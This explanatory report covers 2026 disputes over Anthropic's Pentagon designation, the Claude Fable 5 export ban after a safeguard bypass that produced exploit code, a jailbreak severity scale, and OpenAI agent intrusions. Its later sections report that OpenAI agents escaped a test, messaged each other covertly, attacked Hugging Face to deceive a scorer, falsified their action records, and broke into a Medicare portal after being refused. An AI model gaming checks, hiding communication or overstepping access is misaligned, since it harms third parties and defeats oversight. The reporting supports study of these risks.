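Her main ground was the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

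The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused privately. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth had tied the designation to the contract deadline two days before Amodei publicly refused. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. Anthropic's limits had also been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon granted the company clearances and praised its work.

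Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply because the government had gone beyond ending a contract and had tried to stop private companies from dealing with one another. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test.

She also found that the government violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work without first telling it the grounds or letting it respond. In her view, a hearing could have prevented a mistake, because Anthropic could readily have explained that it had no access to deployed models. She found that the government had shown no emergency that would justify skipping the hearing.

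The third ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts review agencies' decisions. Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. It did not tell Congress what less drastic measures it had considered. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, prepared it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

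Lin gave considerable weight to the government's continued dealings with a supposed saboteur. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum, Michael e-mailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act had also implied that Claude was essential. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with the company, and according to press reports the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model. The Mythos evidence is weaker than the e-mail, since a government might want a model that finds software flaws and still not trust its maker with weapons. The e-mail is difficult to reconcile with the memorandum because Michael wrote both, and both concerned Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

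Lin ruled for the government on some claims. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against the company on one claim concerning five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision to stop using Claude.

### The appeals court in Washington

Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael wrote in September that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Lin had ruled only on Section 3252, so the statement was accurate, though it sounded like defiance of her ruling. Challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic had filed a separate petition in March. That court had refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. MLex's *Anthropic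 denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes the three judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without hostile motive. They reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that it would train in restrictions that blocked work the military considered necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. This reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic having access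 to a deployed model, so Lin's finding on that point still stands.

The two courts disagreed about retaliation. The appeals court majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. It noted that the department had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin had used the continued negotiations as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage, while the appeals court used them as evidence that officials weren't punishing speech. Both inferences are possible, because a government using the label to get Claude on its own terms would have behaved in much the same way.

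Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who like her two colleagues was appointed by a Republican president, dissented. She argued that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority's interpretation is broad. National Law Review points out that it could cover any software company able to push an update or cut off a customer for not paying. It could also cover a safety filter in an OpenAI model, if the Pentagon came to consider the filter an obstacle.

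Neither court decided what limits a military AI contract should contain. The Pentagon may insist on all lawful uses and Anthropic may decline to sell on those terms, but under the Washington ruling a supplier that refuses can now also lose work as a subcontractor. Congress could settle the question by passing a law that restricts autonomous weapons or surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

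On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also still open in October, after the Ninth Circuit paused it to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's order bars the government from enforcing the president's wider ban.

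## The export ban on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. The Pentagon had complained that Claude had too many restrictions, but the Commerce Department acted because officials thought Fable 5's were too easy to get around.

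### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The safety of the public version therefore depended on its safeguards.

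Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

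The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration began talking to Anthropic early that day and spent hours trying to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were about the bypass and nobody had yet called it a threat to national security. Neither side has published phone records or notes of the calls, which could settle the disagreement.

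It is also unclear when Amodei became involved. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises Politico's account, in which Amodei argued on several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. The Anthropic source said that Amodei and others spoke with the administration after officials had announced that they would impose export rules. If so, he may have been arguing against a decision they had already made.

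The most serious disagreement is over whether Amodei refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's account in detail. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first answered that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve it. Amodei clearly didn't withdraw the model when officials asked. It is uncertain whether he also refused to work on a fix, but a fix within 90 minutes was probably impossible, since Anthropic did not announce the fix that ended the ban until 18 days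 later.

Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company made the weaker claim to Axios that officials had received several notices of the launch date and had not objected. Either account would answer the charge that Anthropic surprised the government with the launch, but would not show that officials had accepted a bypass nobody had yet found.

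The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States. The rule for foreign nationals inside the country relies on the concept of a "deemed export", under which American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian programmer in Seattle use Fable 5, or to let its own foreign employees work on it.

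The letter left American citizens free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, which sends their requests to Anthropic automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a deemed export can happen this way too. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff as well as its own. Anthropic chose to comply by cutting off everyone, though it is hard to see what narrower option it could have safely carried out in a few hours.

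The restriction didn't fit the reported problem very well. A bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, and Anthropic already barred access from China. The order also cut off allies, and politicians in Britain and France took it as a warning against depending on American AI. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), National Security Agency (NSA) red teams also lost access to Mythos because they had been using it through Project Glasswing.

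Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, though it cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department regularly sends private "is-informed" letters like this one to chip companies. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, as Just Security explains, but this one covered every foreign national worldwide.

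Lawyers also disagree about whether answering a prompt is an export. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model stays on its server and only text travels to France. The Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers behind it were not designed for AI systems open to the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to do so.

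### What the Amazon finding showed

Officials and Anthropic agreed that Amazon had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but disagreed about what capabilities this exposed. Sacks described the finding as a jailbreak of the protections that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. If he was right, anyone with a Claude account could have turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and let users do nothing more than they could with other public models.

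Anthropic first made this argument within hours of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and published more detailed test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. It then tried at least eight models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, produced it.

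Anthropic ran these tests itself and didn't publish the prompts or the number of attempts. Its first statement had also mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code, the part most likely to alarm officials. But reporting a false result would have been risky, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have run the same comparison.

The bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only the flaws Amazon used. If a weak model and a strong one both solve an easy problem, that doesn't show what the strong one could do with a hard one. A better test would apply the bypass to software with difficult, undiscovered flaws, then compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and rival models. Anthropic would be right about uplift if Fable 5 did no better than the rivals, and Sacks would be right if it came close to Mythos 5. Neither side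 has published such a test.

Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also questionable. The company sorts security tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and says it blocks many tasks that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety. It places Amazon's finding inside that margin. Finding flaws that other models can already find does belong there, but Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks attempts to generate exploits automatically. A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw seems closer to that high-risk group. It may have caused no harm, given what Haiku 4.5 could do, but the safeguard still seems to have failed where Anthropic wanted it to work.

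#### Moussouris's review

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, published the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* on 14 June. She believed she was then the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had sent her for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She set up bug bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

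According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She said they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. Her account supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor, although the planted flaws don't quite fit Anthropic's description of the flaws as previously known. She went further than Anthropic by denying that the researchers had bypassed anything, arguing that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair.

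Defenders do need this, but Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in other people's software. Moussouris also had a settled view of export controls before she saw the report. She had spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement whose rules, as first written, would have required licences for ordinary security work, so her opposition to the ban was predictable. Her description of the tests deserves more weight than her opposition, because Amazon and the government could check it against the report.

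#### The open letter

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signers included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia. They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could all reproduce what had alarmed the White House, so the ban deprived defenders of good tools but did little to hinder attackers.

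Moussouris wrote that her fellow signers had not yet read Amazon's report. Their letter is good evidence of what other models can do, since many of them use such models at work, but it can't confirm what Fable 5 did. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, but that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete, automated attacks. He added that Amazon was not claiming Fable 5 could search an entire operating system's core code for flaws.

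According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signers also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This argument helped Anthropic's case against the ban, but it contradicted the company's claim that Mythos 5 is better at such work than any other model.

#### CAISI's tests

Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tried both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is potentially the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the ban and had little reason to flatter the company. But the only source is Anthropic's own post, which gives no figures and does not describe the tests. The department would probably have objected if Anthropic had invented the finding, but an accurate summary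 could still leave out reservations. If CAISI did think well of the old safeguards, the department had banned the model over protections that its own specialists rated highly.

### The government's best case

The best argument for the ban starts from Anthropic's own warning. In April the company withheld the first Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, a concern that UK AISI's tests partly supported. Two months later it began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. Within three days a major technology company told the Treasury Secretary that it had bypassed those safeguards. Officials who believed Anthropic about the danger could reasonably treat any bypass as urgent. Sacks made this point, writing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

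It also answers the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws was irrelevant, because officials were worried about what Fable 5 might do after a better bypass, and a better bypass of GPT-5.5 would have unlocked less.

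The administration had also begun to doubt Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. According to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access, which they approved, and later disclosed about 50 more. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* adds that, by the Post's account, the additional organisations already had access when Anthropic told the government. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied having such ties. Anthropic cut off its access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without such a threat.

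The Post also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the concern predated Amazon's report and came from an agency with expertise in hacking. Amazon's finding would then have been mainly an opportunity to impose a ban that officials already wanted. The story relied on anonymous sources, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post.

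Finally, officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group, but later accounts of that report differ. Nolan's version says the group had already used Amazon's bypass, Tom's Hardware says it had gained access to Mythos, and Gizmodo takes the story to be about the Korean company. Only Nolan's version would show that an adversary had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor did not know what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* also quotes a person close to the company as saying that Lutnick's letter didn't mention the Korean firm or China. Reuters had reported that the letter cited a fear of military intelligence users in China and Russia, so the two accounts conflict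 unless the source meant that the letter alleged no particular Chinese access.

Secret evidence can justify a temporary order, since officials sometimes have to act before they can explain why. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Amazon had found no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. He argued that the White House must be able to demand this in an emergency and deserves some deference when it does, and that outsiders should look at the evidence afterward.

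Officials gave different reasons for the ban, and these called for different remedies. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the ban once Anthropic had patched the bypass. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own defences, which no patch to Fable 5 could achieve (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If the concern was Chinese access, the remedy would have been stricter vetting of Mythos users. All of these reasons could be true, but without a published explanation, outsiders could not tell which condition Anthropic had to meet. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export limits, asked whether the government's open hostility to Anthropic explained the decision better than any security concern. Sacks denied that the ban was connected to the earlier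 disputes.

### Amazon's position and the objection to Moussouris

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and resells its models to its own cloud customers. Amazon therefore loses money when Anthropic's best product goes offline, which suggests that Jassy was sincerely worried. He may not have expected such a drastic response, and according to Herrera and Nolan, he had raised concerns about every leading developer. But Amazon also has government customers and its own relationship with the administration to protect. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than volunteering a complaint. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

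Axios reports that some people in the administration saw Moussouris, the expert Anthropic had enlisted, as a "radical Democrat". They also held it against her that Chris Krebs praised her analysis. Krebs had led the government's cybersecurity agency until President Trump fired him for contradicting claims of election fraud. Choosing her may have been poor diplomacy while Anthropic was asking the same officials for a favour. But her politics have no bearing on which flaws Fable 5 found, and the administration had the report and could have pointed to anything she had described wrongly. A fairer objection is that Anthropic itself chose the only outside reviewer. A reviewer both sides had picked, or several with different views of export controls, would have been more persuasive.

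### The settlement

Senior Anthropic researchers flew to Washington that weekend to meet officials, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible with current methods.

On 26 June, Lutnick made the first concession by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, but kept the right to change the licence rules again. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the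 version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes more sense if the government cared most about who could use the model than if it mainly worried about a weakness in Fable 5's protections. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He said he withdrew the controls because Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

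The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The 99% figure covers only Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different one. Officials accepted the fix even though the model could still be jailbroken, and Anthropic still described the problem as minor.

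Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had written in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for this technique, but she was right to expect a drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she replied that routine coding and debugging "is the daily work of defense". Anthropic published no figures for the extra refusals, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

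Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. It will tell them about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It also offered staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic says some of this continues work it was already doing, and it wants the law to apply the same rules to all frontier developers. Even in its protest of 12 June, it had said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

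### Scoring the bypass

The ban also prompted Anthropic to publish a draft of the jailbreak scale it is developing with other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, starting with capability gain. If capability gain scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores are added up to give a minimum level, which assessors may raise if it seems to understate the real risk, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix.

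Anthropic did not publish a score for Amazon's finding. The last column below applies the draft's descriptions to what Anthropic, Moussouris and the press have reported.

| Criterion | What scores low | What scores high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond tools the attacker already has | Expert-level results, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
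| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws, but for a limited kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Unclear: the bypass was simple, but the researchers did further work by hand |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public | Low at first, high once the press had described it |

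On Anthropic's evidence, the finding rates CJS-0, and the other three scores don't matter. The closest published example involves Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would get a serious rating for finding it that month, before any other tool could, but CJS-0 for finding it today, because every security scanner already detects it. The flaws in Amazon's test that were already public resemble Log4Shell today. The planted flaws were new, but Anthropic says other models found them too.

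If the bypass also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the capability gain score would be above zero and the remaining scores would count. The bypass's simplicity and the later publicity would then raise the level. The rating therefore depends on testing the bypass on such flaws, and neither side has published that experiment.

The draft favours Anthropic's side of the June argument in one respect, because it measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, as Anthropic did. Officials were more worried about what the same model might do after the next bypass. They could use the rule that lets assessors raise a level, perhaps based on secret intelligence, but outsiders would again have to trust the result. A shared score could still have narrowed the dispute on 12 June, because officials would have had to say what Fable 5 gave an attacker that GPT-5.5 did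 not.

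## OpenAI's agent intrusions and the argument over slowing AI development

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI model had also entered an Australian government health portal in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until August. The intrusions left little doubt about what the models could do. The disputes were mostly about OpenAI's conduct, especially what it had noticed, when, and whom it told. By September, the leading AI companies were also arguing over whether the whole industry should slow AI development.

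### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards turned off.

OpenAI wrote in that first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, because OpenAI had noticed odd behaviour on its own network, but flattering, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. The main attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The July statement did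 credit Hugging Face with stopping the attack.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gave a fuller account that was more damaging to the company. Agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages on 12 May, and one had reached the internet without permission two weeks later. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package store. OpenAI's security staff repaired it and let the hacking tests resume, but the leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the messages were. Within days the agents had built a new message board. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly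 that the company had "missed and failed to act on" them.

OpenAI also made two safeguard claims that are harder to assess. It said its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software ChatGPT customers get. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the incident. The first test used the August version of the monitoring system, which OpenAI had improved partly by learning from the incident, so it doesn't show how well the July version would have done.

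### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

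Both investigations found that the test was partly to blame. Some ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the permitted way because the software flaw the agent is supposed to use can't be exploited. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and many with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

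The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the agents had gone there to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them get a forged solution past the scorer. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

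OpenAI partly accepted this explanation in its August account. It acknowledged that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because of what they believed about the scorer, but it still described looking up solutions online as a main cause. In a summary published under the same title as the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks. The disagreement is therefore about emphasis, but it affects how alarming the incident was, because studying a scorer in order to deceive it is an attack on the methods people use to check what models do, whereas stealing answers is ordinary cheating. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people.

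Hugging Face's own review also found no intent to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". All these conclusions rely on the agents' actions and written reasoning, which may not fully show their motives. Some of that reasoning shows that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while a few refused.

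### The limits on the investigators' access

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. This scope left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which continued until 19 July. The investigators also could not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's response, or how training had produced the behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The joint report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but not its account of what its staff knew beforehand.

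Within those limits, they had unusually good access. OpenAI first offered two days at its offices but invited them back twice, and in the end they had six days and about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. There was also far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

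OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report, apart from the basic terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. As is usual for METR, they took no payment but used free computing credit, in this case about $400,000 of it. Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Their candour makes the findings more believable, but the arrangement would be a poor model for investigating a company that had something to hide. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that independent researchers should ideally conduct such investigations, or at least review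 them.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching Australian government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It was supposed to use published statistics. When a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information, the model gained unauthorised access to the portal. In New York on 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

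Both sides said they had found no sign that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. OpenAI's first statement said that the information the agent had accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Five days later, OpenAI apologised and gave a longer list in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) includes much of that list. The table compares OpenAI's list with what ministers had said when they announced the breach.

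| Body | Australian ministers | OpenAI's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Unauthorised access to public and non-public files | The model ran commands, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Normal use of public information | A public tool gave the model configuration details and operational logs |
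| Victorian Department of Health | Normal use of public information | Agents used an exposed access key to get configuration details and survey totals, and it is unclear whether these should have been open to them |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Normal use of public information | The downloads appear to have been public, but attempts to get past access controls failed |

OpenAI's later account was worse for the company than its first statement, which had not mentioned credentials or the files the model wrote. It was also less reassuring than the ministers' account of the other three bodies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had called the impact "relatively minor". The government had reasons to play it down, since its systems had failed to notice the intruder, but Marles was speaking early in the investigation and may not have had the details. The Australian Signals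 Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation, and investigators could check OpenAI's list against the portal's records.

### Why the notice came so late

OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August, while the company says mid-August. By TechRadar's date, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it to the Australians. Services Australia took five more days to tell the Signals Directorate, and the news reached Albanese the following weekend. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complained about the delay and the use of the mailbox, but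 he also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, represented the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He gave two reasons for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

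The second reason explains the choice of mailbox better than it explains the month's wait. The first is harder to accept, because in July OpenAI had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face one day after it made the connection. The victim had already announced that attack, though, so OpenAI had less to lose by speaking early. Nobody else knew about the Australian breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a breach it could have kept quiet, but the case also shows how much the public depends on the company to report on itself.

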